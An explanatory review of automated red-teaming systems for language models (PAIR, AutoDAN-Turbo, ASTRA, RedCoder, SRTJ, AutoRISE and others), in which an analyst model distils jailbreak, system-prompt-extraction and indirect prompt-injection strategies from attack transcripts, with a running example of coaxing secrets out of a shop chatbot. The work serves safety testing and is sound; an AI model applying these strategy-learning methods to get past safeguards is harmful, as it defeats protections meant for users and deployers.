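# Automated red teaming with a separate model that learns attack strategies from transcripts

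## What does a separate analyst add to automated red teaming?

Red teaming means attacking a system on behalf of the people responsible for it, to find its weaknesses before anyone hostile does. NIST, the US standards agency, defines the AI version in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". With a language model, this mostly means writing messages. *How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes testers who learn what the model is not supposed to do, then prompt it repeatedly with different strategies to get it to do those things. Some practitioners find this too narrow, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) objects to treating the exercise as a hunt for clever ways to break a model and asks teams to look at the organisation and incentives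 around a product as well. Automated red teaming focuses on finding ways to break the model, at a scale that people cannot match.

### From human testers to attacking models

Human testers are inventive but slow and expensive. In *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, an overview of the field, Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) write that crowdworkers also tend to fall back on templates, so paying for more attacks adds little coverage. Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) at Microsoft add in *AUTORISE* that manual testing cannot keep up with the rate at which companies now deploy models.

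*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) is the usual starting point for automated red teaming. One language model wrote test questions, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind chatbot answered them, and a classifier (a smaller model trained to recognise offensive text) flagged the bad answers. The study and the chatbot are now old, but this arrangement is still used. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 3.7% of the half a million questions written without feedback, producing 18,444 failures that nobody had to find by hand.

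Perez and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the question-writer, rewarding it for each reply the classifier judged offensive. The most aggressive version drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the same word. It repeated one successful pattern and rarely tried others. What it had learned was also stored in its weights, so a developer could only guess at it by reading the questions.

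A year later, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), an older method that people still use. PAIR uses a conversation instead of training. An attacking model receives a goal and writes a prompt meant to make a target model override its safety rules (a "jailbreak"). The target model replies, and a judge decides whether the reply counts as a jailbreak. If it does not, the attacking model gets the prompt, reply and score, then writes a revised prompt and a short note on how much the last revision helped. Chao and colleagues ran thirty of these conversations in parallel for each goal, with at most three attempts in each, so each goal took at most ninety queries.

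On a benchmark of 100 harmful goals, PAIR found a jailbreak for 88% of them against Vicuna (an open model of the time), 48% against GPT-4, 4% against Llama-2 and none against Claude 2. Its successful attacks took an average of 10 queries against Vicuna and about 24 against GPT-4, compared with some 256,000 for the leading method of optimising strings of characters. In 2026, PAIR is mostly used as a baseline or as a component of other systems. *JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a baseline, and *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a red-teaming system that includes PAIR among several components.

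PAIR doesn't carry memory from one goal to the next. Each of the thirty conversations has access only to its own history, and the next goal starts with an empty one. If the attacking model finds on goal 12 that a certain kind of appeal works, it can't use that on goal 13. In *AutoDAN-Turbo*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) blamed this missing knowledge for attacks that were often weak and too alike, and had another model write the knowledge down.

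### One round, step by step

Terms vary between papers, so the ones used here are defined first. The *target* is the model or application under test. The *attacker* is the model that writes messages to the target. The *judge* decides whether a reply counts as a successful attack, or scores it; it can be a language model, a trained classifier or a plain rule. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) describes the standard set-up with just these three parts. A *transcript* is the record of the attacker's messages and the target's replies, usually with the judge's score.

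The added model, the *analyst*, reads transcripts and writes or revises *strategies*, which are reusable descriptions of how to attack, more general than any single message. It sends nothing to the target. Liu and colleagues call it a summarizer. *RedCoder* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which covers attacks on models that write software, calls it a strategy analyst. A *round* is one pass of attacking, judging, analysing and revising.

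Suppose an online garden shop has a chatbot whose hidden instructions contain four secrets it must not tell customers: a staff discount code, the wholesale price of a lawnmower, the date of the next sale and the name of a supplier. The developer wants to know how well the chatbot keeps these secrets.

The attacker receives one goal, getting the discount code, and the only strategy available so far, posing as a member of staff. It does not receive the chatbot's instructions. It writes a message from an imaginary new employee who needs the code. The chatbot receives only its own instructions and this message, neither of which suggests a test. It replies that it cannot share staff codes and adds, unprompted, that they change on the first of the month. The judge here is a rule that searches the reply for the code, and because the code is not there, it records a failure.

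The attacker makes five attempts at each of the four secrets, and each attempt is a short conversation. The judge marks three of the twenty transcripts as successes, two for the sale date and one for the supplier.

The analyst now reads all twenty conversations with their verdicts. The chatbot refused every time the attacker claimed to be staff, whichever secret it was after. But the chatbot often volunteered details *about* a secret, and in all three successes the attacker had happened to discuss such details first. Someone who read only the five discount-code conversations would see only failures and have no success to compare them with. The analyst then writes a strategy entry with a name ("start with the surroundings"), a sentence on when to use it, a sentence on how, and a warning that staff claims have not worked. In round two, the attacker receives this entry along with its goal and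 writes its own message to the chatbot.

The usual measure of all this is the *attack success rate*, or ASR. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, define it as the average of the judge's verdicts, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. In the shop that gives 3 out of 20, or 15% of attempts. Many papers count goals instead. Wen and colleagues, for instance, take the highest score $m_i$ that the judge gave to any attempt at goal $i$, and count the goal as broken if $m_i$ reaches a fixed threshold $\tau$. With $N$ goals in all,

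$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of goals with } m_i \ge \tau}{N},$$

so a single hit is enough to break a goal, however many other attempts at it failed. By this measure the same twenty transcripts give 2 goals out of 4, or 50%. The PAIR figures above also count goals, with up to ninety tries at each.

### Why take the analysis away from the attacker?

One advantage of a separate analyst is that it can look for patterns across conversations. Wen and colleagues group failed attacks by type of harm and have a model look for recurring patterns in each group, so that no single failure weighs too heavily. Not all analysts work this way. Mo and colleagues have theirs compare a failed conversation with the successful one that followed it. In *SIR*, by Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), the analyst diagnoses each failed run by itself, and the system draws on many runs only through a shared store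 of all the lessons.

A stronger claim is that the lessons in that store, the *strategy library*, carry over to goals that the system has never attacked. Xiong and colleagues tested this on AI agents that operate a computer for a user. Their attacker planted instructions in a forum post that the agent would read, and an attack counted only if the agent carried out both the planted task and the user's own. They froze the library and compared the attacker with and without the discovered lessons on 50 new tasks. With the lessons, the share of tasks with a successful attack rose from 28 to 48% on Claude Opus 4.6, from 12 to 20% on Claude Opus 4.8, and from 6 to 26% on Gemini 3.5 Flash. The increase on all three models is encouraging, but 50 tasks is a small sample, and the Opus 4.8 result is a difference of only four tasks, from six to ten.

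*Genesis* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) tests this by removing parts of a system that attacks agents that use websites. An Attacker hides text in a page, a Scorer rates what the agent then does, and a Strategist reads the task, the hidden text, the agent's behaviour and the score, then saves a strategy for later use. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, the full system succeeded on 53.0% of tasks within ten tries, compared with 29.9% without the Strategist. Learning from the logs clearly helps, but the comparison doesn't show whether a *separate* model has to do it, because it did not include an attacker that kept its own notes. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) includes one test with such an attacker, which carries lessons from one task to the next.

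A separate analyst can also record what it learns in a form people can read. Each entry that Xiong and colleagues' analyst writes has a name, a diagnosis of the failure, an account of how to get round it, guidance for the attacker and an example, all in plain language. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) likewise asks for written guidance instead of ready-made attack text, in the hope of capturing principles rather than memorising cases. A developer can read such an entry and act on it, which was hardly possible with the weights of Perez and colleagues' question-writer. *Profit is the Red Team* (2026) shows the defensive use in economic games, where agents bargain and trade and the attacker tries to profit at the target's expense. When a short list of rules drawn from the most damaging transcripts was added to the target's prompt, its average gains rose sharply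 in three of the games. The hardened target faced the same attacker that had produced the transcripts, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do against a new one. A readable diagnosis can also be wrong. Xiong and colleagues call their analyst's output candidate principles, and note that not every failed run reflects a defence.

A separate analyst can use the same model as the attacker. Xiong and colleagues use Grok-4.3 for both jobs and separate them by giving each session different instructions and different material to read. Wen and colleagues use two models, a strong one (Claude Sonnet 4.5) for diagnosis and a small one (Qwen2.5-7B) to write most of the attacks, so the expensive model has less text to produce.

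Having a separate analyst read the transcripts also has a drawback. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) observes that most methods combine two jobs, working out why an attack failed and proposing the next one, and tests who should do each. With an outside critic and an outside attacker, attacks succeeded on 57.3% of tasks. When the target's own session explained the failure and an outside attacker wrote the next attack, they succeeded on 63.2%. The outside critic has only the record that the surrounding software passes to it, while the target's session still holds its instructions, the results of its tool use and sometimes its reasoning. Removing the reasoning alone lowered success by between 6 and 17 percentage points. When the target also wrote the next attack, success fell to 46.2%, partly because it refused much more often.

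This result supports separating diagnosis from attack, but it weakens the assumption that an outsider reading the transcript can diagnose best. It does not settle whether a separate analyst is useful, because the critics in this experiment looked at one task at a time and never had to find patterns across tasks.

### Prompts, strategies and programs

Systems also differ in what they revise between rounds. Gautam and colleagues sort earlier methods on this basis, and their scheme is a useful one. (They include methods that tinker with individual tokens, the word fragments a model reads, which need no analyst.)

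PAIR revises a *prompt*. In the shop example, it rewords the imaginary employee's message until the target model reveals the discount code. The finished message may work very well for getting that code, but Wen and colleagues note that results of this kind are often specific to one goal.

The kind of analyst described so far revises a written *strategy*. A strategy such as "Start with the surroundings" applies to both the supplier's name and the code, but the attacker still has to turn it into a message each time and may do so badly.

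The *program* is the code around all this, which determines which strategy goes with which goal, whether to combine two strategies, how many attempts each secret gets and what happens after a refusal. In PAIR and most strategy-library systems, researchers write that code once and don't change it. Gautam and colleagues let a coding agent rewrite it, and *AgenticRed* (2026) similarly asks a model for the complete code of a new attack workflow. A revised program could, for example, stop using staff claims after one refusal and use the remaining attempts elsewhere, whereas a strategy note can only recommend this.

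The categories overlap. Zhang and colleagues' Strategist can save a strategy as text or code, and Wen and colleagues' written strategies can come with scripts.

### One reply is one draw

Whatever the system revises, its evidence is the target's replies, and a language model usually *samples* its replies. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Chao and colleagues write this as $R \sim q_T(P)$, meaning that the reply $R$ is drawn from a distribution that the target $T$ assigns to the prompt $P$. They set the randomness as low as the settings allowed in their own experiments, but as Freenor and colleagues point out, deployed applications typically keep some of it, so the same attack, word for word, can fail on one try and succeed on the next. Each attack therefore has its own success probability against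 a given target, but a single try either succeeds or fails. If the imaginary employee's message would extract the code one time in five, then four times out of five the analyst receives a transcript of a polite refusal and can't tell from it whether the message sometimes works or never does.

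## How does an analyst turn transcripts into reusable strategies?

A single transcript rarely shows why an attack worked or failed, because the message's tone, length, cover story or way of asking could have made the difference. Analysts therefore often compare two attempts that ended differently and look for what changed. Liu and colleagues built AutoDAN-Turbo around this comparison in 2024. Some later systems also use it, while others take a different approach.

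### From a pair of attempts to a named strategy

AutoDAN-Turbo keeps a log in which each row holds a message from the attacker, the target's reply and a score. The judge, a small language model, scores each reply from 1 to 10 in half-point steps. A flat refusal scores 1, a vague outline of the harmful content scores between 2 and 5, and a reply that scores above 8.5 is detailed enough to act on.

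The library starts empty. In a warm-up stage, the attacker improvises against 50 harmful requests, with up to 150 attempts at each, and moves on early if a reply scores above 8.5. The program then draws two rows at random from the log for one request, $(P_i, R_i, S_i)$ and $(P_j, R_j, S_j)$, and compares their scores before the analyst reads either message. Liu and colleagues define a strategy as text that raises the judge's score when the attacker adds it, so if $S_j > S_i$, the program counts $P_j$ as containing a strategy that $P_i$ lacks.

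The analyst only has to identify the strategy. It receives both messages, both replies and the fact that the second attack was stronger, but not the scores. It also receives about forty labels for persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority or time pressure, and the strategies already in the library, so that it can return an existing strategy instead of inventing a duplicate. It returns a short name and a one-sentence definition, and the program attaches $P_j$ as an example.

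Suppose the judge in the garden shop example scored replies from 1 to 10 instead of searching for the discount code. The imaginary employee's message gets a flat refusal and scores 1. A second message opens with a question about how staff codes work in general, gets the detail about monthly changes, and scores 4. The program passes this pair to the analyst, which might name the difference "start with the surroundings". But the second message may also have been shorter and more polite, so the analyst has to choose which difference to write down.

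Once the library has its first entries, AutoDAN-Turbo moves to its main set of requests and keeps learning as it attacks. It now compares each attempt with the previous one on the same request. In the published pseudocode for this stage, even a tied score counts as an improvement.

Liu and colleagues also checked the analyst against people. Five evaluators from outside the team looked at 20 attack messages and chose the best description of each from five options, one of which was the analyst's own answer. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa,

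$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The analyst scored 0.81 when it ran on Gemma-7B and 0.63 when it ran on the much larger Llama-2-70B. However, the evaluators saw only the attack message, and not the weaker one it had beaten. Their answers show that the names fit the messages, which is different from showing that the named feature raised the score.

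### How the attacker finds a strategy again

A library with dozens of entries is too long to paste into every prompt, and most of it won't be relevant. AutoDAN-Turbo therefore chooses strategies based on the target's latest reply. It files each strategy under $R_i$, the reply that came before the improvement. An embedding model turns $R_i$ into a list of numbers (an embedding), with similar numbers for texts that have similar meanings. If the target's latest reply resembles $R_i$, the strategy that worked after $R_i$ may work again.

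To retrieve strategies, the program embeds the target's latest reply and finds the $2k$ entries with the most similar keys. It then ranks those entries by their score gain, $S_j - S_i$, and keeps the top $k$.

The attacker's instructions depend on the size of the strategies' gains. If the highest gain is above 5, the attacker has to use that strategy alone. If the highest is lower, the attacker receives every strategy with a gain between 2 and 5 and may combine them. If no gain reaches 2, the program tells the attacker to avoid those strategies and try something new. "Start with the surroundings" has a gain of 3, so the attacker could combine it with others if no strategy's gain were above 5.

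The gain is a rough measure of a strategy's quality. A message that scores 9 has a gain of 8 if the program happens to pair it with a flat refusal that scored 1, but a gain of only 3 if the other reply scored 6. A strategy's rank can therefore depend as much on the pairing as on the strategy itself.

Filing by reply also leaves the attacker without help on its first attempt at a request, because there is no reply yet to look up. *ASTRA* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, a different team from AutoDAN-Turbo's) avoids this by filing each strategy under the harmful request the attacker was working on. The attacker can then look up strategies from similar requests before it sends anything. The drawback is that a request describes only what the attacker wants, not how this particular target resists. In the garden shop, if the attacker went after the lawnmower's secret price, ASTRA's method would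 find strategies that had worked on other secret prices. AutoDAN-Turbo's would find strategies that had worked after a similar refusal, whichever secret the attacker was after.

### What AutoDAN-Turbo's library achieved

The main test used HarmBench, a standard set of 400 harmful requests, on eight models from 2023 and 2024. With Llama-3-70B as both attacker and analyst, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on an average of 57.7% of requests, with up to 150 attempts at each. Rainbow Teaming, which uses eight strategies that people wrote in advance, succeeded on 33.1%, and PAIR on 22.8%. AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate ranged from 34.3% on Llama-2-7B to 88.5% on GPT-4 Turbo. In a wider comparison with Gemma-7B as the attacker, it succeeded on only 3.0% of requests to Claude 2, about the same as methods without a library.

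These figures come from the same 400 requests that AutoDAN-Turbo had already gone through five times to build its library, so the requests were not a held-out set. Liu and colleagues gave the competing methods the same total number of attempts, but a method like PAIR can't carry anything over between requests. When they tried the library on harmful requests from other collections, the success rate fell by less than 4%, so rehearsal on the same requests explains little of the result.

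AutoDAN-Turbo's progress during learning is indirect evidence that the strategy library matters. After 4,000 queries to Llama-3-70B (ten per request), it had broken 11.3% of requests, close to PAIR's 9.5%. It reached 46.0% after 10,000 queries and 63.8% after 50,000, while PAIR stopped at 21.5%. This widening gap is consistent with the idea that stored strategies improved the attacks, although the two systems differ in other ways too.

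Once the library existed, a successful attack took 6.7 queries on average, compared with 52.6 for PAIR. The 6.7 figure excludes the queries used for learning, and at these rates an attacker would need about 1,100 successful attacks to offset 50,000 learning queries.

Liu and colleagues also gave the same library to different attackers, which gives some idea of how much success depends on the attacker. The library was a frozen set of 21 strategies learned against Llama-2-7B. Against Llama-3-70B, the attacker running on Llama-2-7B broke 41.3% of requests and the one running on Llama-3-70B broke 58.8%. When the stronger attacker could extend the library, the number of strategies grew to 33, but its success rate rose only to 60.5%. Switching to the stronger attacker therefore raised the success rate by 17.5 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points from letting it add strategies.

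Researchers usually measure what a component contributes through an ablation, removing or replacing it and running the system again. The closest the AutoDAN-Turbo experiments come to this is replacing the judge's numerical scores with a verdict on whether each reply was better than the last one, worse or about the same. After 8,000 queries, success on Llama-3-70B was 34.4% with these verdicts and 38.8% with scores, and on Gemma-7B the two were nearly equal. Comparing attempts therefore still works with a cruder judge, but this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of either the analyst or the library.

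### Comparing whole conversations

RedCoder, by Mo and colleagues, compares attempts as AutoDAN-Turbo does, but each attempt is a conversation. The attacker, running on GPT-4o, tries to get a coding model to produce code with a security flaw. For each coding task, it has 20 conversations of at most five turns with a practice opponent, a Llama-3-8B model behind a filter that can block unsafe answers. After each conversation, Amazon CodeGuru, a commercial tool, scans the code for known weaknesses to determine whether the attack succeeded. The attacker sees the result before it tries again.

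When a failed conversation is followed by a successful one on the same task, the analyst reads both in full and summarises the change in the attacker's behaviour that it thinks made the difference. Mo and colleagues describe the causal link between such a change and the success as a hypothesis.

The two conversations share a task, and the attacker wrote the second with access to the first, so they match better than two rows drawn at random from a log. But the analyst has more to explain, because a five-turn conversation can change direction at any turn.

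The program splits a successful conversation into turns, each with one message and one reply, and uses every turn as a key to the same strategy summary. In a later attack, it embeds the latest turn and fetches the strategy with the most similar key, so the attacker can receive different advice as the conversation moves on.

For RedCoder, Mo and colleagues also used the 2,098 successes from the practice conversations to train a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, which then took over as the attacker. This makes RedCoder's results harder to interpret, because some of what the system learned is in its library and some is in the new attacker's weights.

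The test set contained 170 coding tasks covering 43 types of weakness. The measure was the share of conversations in which at least one reply contained code that CodeGuru flagged.

| Target | Direct request | RedCoder |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 9.4% | 39.4% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 23.5% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 14.7% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 9.4% | 40.0% |

Any weakness counted, whether or not the task was meant to produce it, and a conversation of several turns gives a model more chances to write flawed code than a direct request does. Those extra chances can't be the main explanation, because ActorAttack, which also uses conversations of up to five turns, stayed between 2 and 12% on the same targets. The scanner, CodeGuru, also seems reliable enough for this purpose. A PhD student who reviewed 20 conversations by hand agreed with it on 18 and found a weakness it had missed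 in each of the other two.

Mo and colleagues then tested the library on CodeGemma and CodeLlama. They compared the full system with an attacker that had no strategies, one whose strategies came only from successful conversations, and one that looked up a single strategy after the first turn and kept it throughout. Every version with a library beat the version without one, and the full system did best on both models. This supports having the analyst compare failed conversations with successful ones and letting the advice change during a conversation.

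In a test on 20 types of weakness that appeared in neither the practice conversations nor the main test, RedCoder got flawed code from Qwen2.5-Coder in 65.0% of cases with the strategy library and 58.75% without it. That gap amounts to little more than one of the 20 tasks. Most of RedCoder's success on new material therefore seems to come from the trained attacker, with a modest amount from the written strategies.

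### Learning from failures

Most attacks on a well-defended target fail, so a system that learns only from improvements discards most of its transcripts. AutoDAN-Turbo and RedCoder use failures mainly as the weaker half of a pair. In other systems, the analyst studies failures on their own.

Xiong and colleagues go furthest in this direction. Their analyst studies attacks on agents that operate a computer, and it reads only shortened logs of failed runs. For each run, it identifies the defence that blocked the attack, the step at which the agent refused or avoided the task, and the reasoning the agent gave. Following a second set of instructions, it then proposes three to five strategies that are meant to get past those defences and aren't already in the library, ranked by how well it expects them to work. These strategies are predictions that have yet to succeed, whereas AutoDAN-Turbo's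 analyst names a strategy only after at least one message has done better with it.

ASTRA learns from every attempt and doesn't need pairs. A judge scores the reply from 1 to 10, and the score determines what the analyst writes. For a 10, the analyst explains why the attack worked and how to reuse it, and the entry goes into a library of effective strategies. For a score above 5 but below 10, it describes what was promising, what held the attack back and how to improve it. For a score of 5 or below, it explains why the attack failed and writes a warning, which goes into a library of ineffective strategies. For each new request, the attacker receives the three most relevant entries from each library.

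Liu, Chen and colleagues tested ASTRA on HarmBench with a limit of ten queries per request, starting with empty libraries. It succeeded on 80.6% of requests on average across eight target models, compared with 60.0% for the next best method. Its success rate was 93.8% on GPT-4o, 91.0% on GPT-4.1 and 36.0% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Successful attacks needed 2.4 queries on average. GPT-4o provided both the scores ASTRA learned from and the final verdicts, so any replies that this judge tends to overrate would count in ASTRA's favour. AutoDAN-Turbo used a separate classifier for its final results.

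ASTRA's ablations are more informative than its headline figures because they isolate the analyst's effect. They cover five of the eight targets, and each rate is again the share of requests broken within ten queries.

| Version of ASTRA | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Full system | 71.9% |
| Without the ineffective library | 65.4% |
| Without the promising library | 65.3% |
| Pass or fail instead of scores | 62.1% |
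| Raw logs instead of the analyst's strategies | 61.7% |
| Without the effective library | 58.6% |
| Without retrieval | 48.5% |

When the attacker received raw logs of earlier attacks instead of the analyst's summaries, its success rate fell by about ten points. Without any retrieval, it fell by a further thirteen. If these two versions are otherwise alike, more than half of the benefit comes from showing the attacker relevant past attempts, and the rest comes from having the analyst summarize them first.

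Records of failure also helped, though less than records of success. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the hardest target, removing the warnings lowered success by 3 points, and removing the effective strategies lowered it by 13. These differences may overstate the value of each library, because removing one could have left the attacker with six entries instead of nine, and Liu, Chen and colleagues found that success rises with the number of entries up to a point.

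ASTRA's success rate, like AutoDAN-Turbo's, depended heavily on which attacker model used the strategy library. With the same frozen strategies, ASTRA succeeded on 54.5% of requests against Llama-3-8B when GLM-4.5 was the attacker and 32.5% when a Gemini 2 Flash model was.

### Rules with a track record

*SRTJ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) aims to make strategies more general and to track how well they work. When an attack succeeds, the analyst derives a rule from it, optionally comparing the successful message with earlier failures on the same goal. The rule must describe the approach without copying the message or mentioning the goal. A further step converts the rule into machine-readable labels for its strategy, format, tone and constraints, such as "storytelling" or "dialogue".

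The system uses failed attempts to guide the next attempt, but it doesn't derive rules from them. The judge writes a short explanation of what went wrong, and the program blocks the exact combination of rules that failed for the remaining attempts at that goal.

The program also counts how often the attacker has used each rule and how often the attack then succeeded. Rules with good records move from short-term to long-term memory, and the program sets aside those that keep failing. To choose rules for a new attack, it gives each one a score that includes the term

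$$\hat{p} + c\sqrt{\frac{\log U}{\max(u, 1)}},$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of the rule's uses that succeeded, $u$ is the number of uses, $U$ is the total number of uses of all the rules under consideration, and $c$ sets how much weight to give to exploration. Take one rule with 3 successes in 4 uses and another with 30 in 40. Both have a $\hat{p}$ of 0.75, but the second part of the formula is about three times as large for the first rule, so the program is more likely to try it again and find out whether its record holds up. A logic solver then picks a small set of rules that score well and don't contradict each other, and the attacker turns them into a message.

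On HarmBench, SRTJ succeeded on 94.0% of goals against GPT-3.5, 90.5% against GPT-4o, 92.0% against Llama-3-70B and 75.0% against Llama-3-8B. It averaged 87.9% across the four, compared with 62.4% for the best competing method that sends only single messages. Each SRTJ figure uses the best of five rounds for that target. Using the fifth round for all four gives an average of 86.4%, so the choice makes little difference here. Success didn't improve steadily from round to round. On GPT-4o, for instance, it fell from 82.5% to 78.5% before rising to 90.5%.

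SRTJ used GPT-4o both as the judge inside the loop and for the final verdict. To check whether this mattered, Li and colleagues replaced the inner judge with two open models and kept GPT-4o for the final verdict. The success rate against GPT-4o was 89.0% with the smaller judge and 97.0% with the larger. A successful attack took 3.7 attempts with the smaller judge and 2.2 with the larger. The results don't depend on the system learning from the same judge that marks it, and better feedback reduces the number of attempts it needs.

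Abstract rules also take up less space than examples. Against Llama-3-8B, a library that stored every successful message grew to 171 entries and about 278,000 tokens, while SRTJ's library held 56 rules and about 45,000 tokens. Attacks using the smaller library succeeded clearly more often. This agrees with ASTRA's result that summaries work better than raw logs, but it is weaker evidence that the analyst helps, because the library of stored messages also lacked SRTJ's filtering and pruning.

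### What the analyst gets to read

The five systems give their analysts quite different material.

| System | What the analyst reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo, by Liu and colleagues | Two messages and their replies, and which attack was stronger | A name and a definition |
| RedCoder, by Mo and colleagues | A failed conversation and the successful one after it | A summary of what changed |
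| SIR, by Xiong and colleagues | Shortened logs of failed runs, with the agent's stated reasoning | A diagnosis, then new strategies |
| ASTRA, by Liu, Chen and colleagues | One attempt, with its score | Instructions for reuse, suggestions for improvement, or a warning |
| SRTJ, by Li and colleagues | A successful message, with or without earlier failures and their replies | A general rule |

A target's replies can show the analyst how an attack fell short. The garden shop's chatbot refused to give the staff code but mentioned when the codes change, and an analyst that saw only the attacker's message and a verdict of "failure" would miss that clue. In SRTJ's published algorithm, the step that writes a rule receives the goal, the successful message and the history of failures, but not the reply to the successful message, so it has to infer what worked from the wording of the attack.

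The drop from 71.9 to 62.1% in ASTRA's ablation suggests that scores give the analyst useful information that a pass/fail verdict leaves out. With only pass or fail, a near miss looks the same as a flat refusal, so the analyst has no reason to develop the near miss further.

Whole conversations and logs contain the most information, but they also give the analyst more text in which to find a spurious explanation. They are still incomplete, because all five analysts see the target only from the outside. For Kang and colleagues, the target's own session was the better critic because it had an inside view.

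### Did the change in the attack cause the change in the result?

All of these analysts assume that if the outcome changed, a change in the attack caused it. Let $\mu(P)$ be the average score that a message $P$ would get if the attacker sent it many times. AutoDAN-Turbo observes that the second message scored higher than the first ($S_j > S_i$) and infers that it would also score higher on average ($\mu(P_j) > \mu(P_i)$). The analyst then infers that the difference it has named between the two messages is the reason.

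The first inference is fairly safe if the target always gives the same answer to the same message. Liu and colleagues come close to this by setting the randomness of their models to zero. If the target samples its replies, the second message may have done better by chance. Systems that study one attempt at a time have the same problem. ASTRA, for example, would usually list the imaginary employee's message, which has a one-in-five chance of success, among its ineffective strategies, with a written explanation of why it doesn't work.

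The second inference can fail even when the target is perfectly consistent. AutoDAN-Turbo's attacker receives only the goal and the retrieved strategies, not its own previous message, so two neighbouring attempts can differ in almost everything. The analyst picks out one difference, but another may explain why one message worked better. One could check this directly by adding only the named feature to the weaker message and sending it again.

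These systems instead test strategies by reusing them. If a strategy really works, attacks that use it should keep succeeding, and the results on new requests and new targets suggest that many of the stored strategies do help. SRTJ makes this check more systematic by keeping running counts, so a rule that was stored because of one lucky success will soon build up a poor record. But each count combines different goals and different messages, so it doesn't show how reliably any one attack works. SRTJ also credits a success to every rule in the combination that produced it, so a rule that contributes nothing can earn a good record by appearing alongside one that does.

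## What changes when the analyst rewrites the attack program itself?

In AutoDAN-Turbo, ASTRA and the other systems with a strategy library, the analyst chooses what goes into the library, while the researchers' code controls everything else. AutoRISE, built by Gautam and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the analyst rewrite that code too. Its analyst is a coding agent, a model that can open and edit files and run programs (Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6).

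### How AutoRISE edits and tests its program

The attack program is a single Python file. It starts with nine known attack techniques, each with a template and a weight that sets how often the program uses it. For each attempt, the program picks a technique, a target and one of eight categories of harm, and a separate model turns the template into a message. The list of targets, the judges and the scoring code are in other files, which the coding agent may not change.

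At the start of a round, the agent reads the results of the previous one, including success rates for each technique and each target, the judges' reasons, and samples of the target's replies. It also rereads a notebook it has kept since the first round. It then writes down a hypothesis about why the last version did well or badly, edits the file to test that hypothesis, and runs the new program for five minutes. If the score goes up, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise, it restores the previous version but keeps a record of the attempt in the notebook.

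Every version gets the same five minutes, however complicated it is. The score for a round is

$$S = 0.60\,r + 0.10\,d + 0.10\,n + 0.10\,c_{\text{cat}} + 0.10\,c_{\text{target}},$$

where $r$ is the share of attempts that succeeded. The other terms discourage the agent from repeating one trick. Diversity, $d$, measures how different the round's messages are from each other, using embeddings. Novelty, $n$, is the share of messages that don't closely resemble any message from the last three rounds. The last two terms measure coverage: $c_{\text{cat}}$ is the share of harm categories with at least three successes, and $c_{\text{target}}$ is the share of targets with at least one.

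In the garden shop, each of the four secrets could count as a category. The first round had 3 successes in 20 attempts, so $r = 0.15$. No secret had three successes, so $c_{\text{cat}} = 0$, and at least one attack succeeded against the only target, so $c_{\text{target}} = 1$. If $d = 0.5$ and $n = 1$, the score is 0.34. Suppose the next edit produces 4 successes, again with no more than two for any one secret, but 40% of its messages resemble earlier ones. Then $r = 0.20$, $n = 0.6$ and the score is 0.33, so the agent discards the edit even though more attacks succeeded.

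An analyst with free access to the code can also do some of the attacker's work. It can write functions that assemble a message from parts, without the separate model that normally writes it. In one run, the analyst wrote eight such functions. It still took no part in the conversations with the target, but it had decided much of the wording in advance.

### Three judges and 1,100 human labels

AutoRISE's score depends mostly on $r$, which depends on three judge models from different companies (GPT-5.2, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3.2). The judges read each message and reply, and an attack succeeds if at least two of them label the reply harmful. Each judge also rates severity from 0 to 5 and gives a short reason, which the coding agent can read later.

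Gautam and colleagues checked the judges' vote against 1,100 human-labelled message-and-reply pairs from three public datasets. With instructions borrowed from an existing benchmark, the judges caught 91% of the harmful replies, but only 67% of the replies they flagged were harmful, because they tended to count any engagement with a sensitive topic as a success. The researchers then told the judges to decide whether the reply itself would help someone do harm. With these new instructions, 91% of flagged replies were harmful, and the judges still caught 86% of the harmful ones. Agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.46 to 0.79.

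This check matters because an agent that learned from the first version would have spent its rounds collecting replies that only sounded dangerous. But it covers easier conditions than some of AutoRISE's own runs. The published figures imply that about half of the replies in the two larger datasets were harmful, and that the judges wrongly flagged about 4% of the harmless ones. Against newer models, AutoRISE spent many rounds with a success rate of 1 to 5%. The error rate there was probably lower than 4%, because plain refusals are easy to judge. Even so, a rate of 1% would account for a good part of the successes the agent was studying.

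### Does free editing beat adding strategies?

Gautam and colleagues tested how much the freedom to edit code helps by running three versions of AutoRISE against GPT-4.1 for 30 rounds each. All three started from the same nine techniques. The first version could change only numbers, such as the weights. The second could also rewrite the templates and add new ones, much like an analyst with a strategy library. The third could change anything in the file. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

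| What the agent could change | First round | Best round | Average of rounds 18–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 17% | 55% | 46% |
| Numbers and templates | 30% | 83% | 64% |
| Anything in the file | 21% | 85% | 79% |

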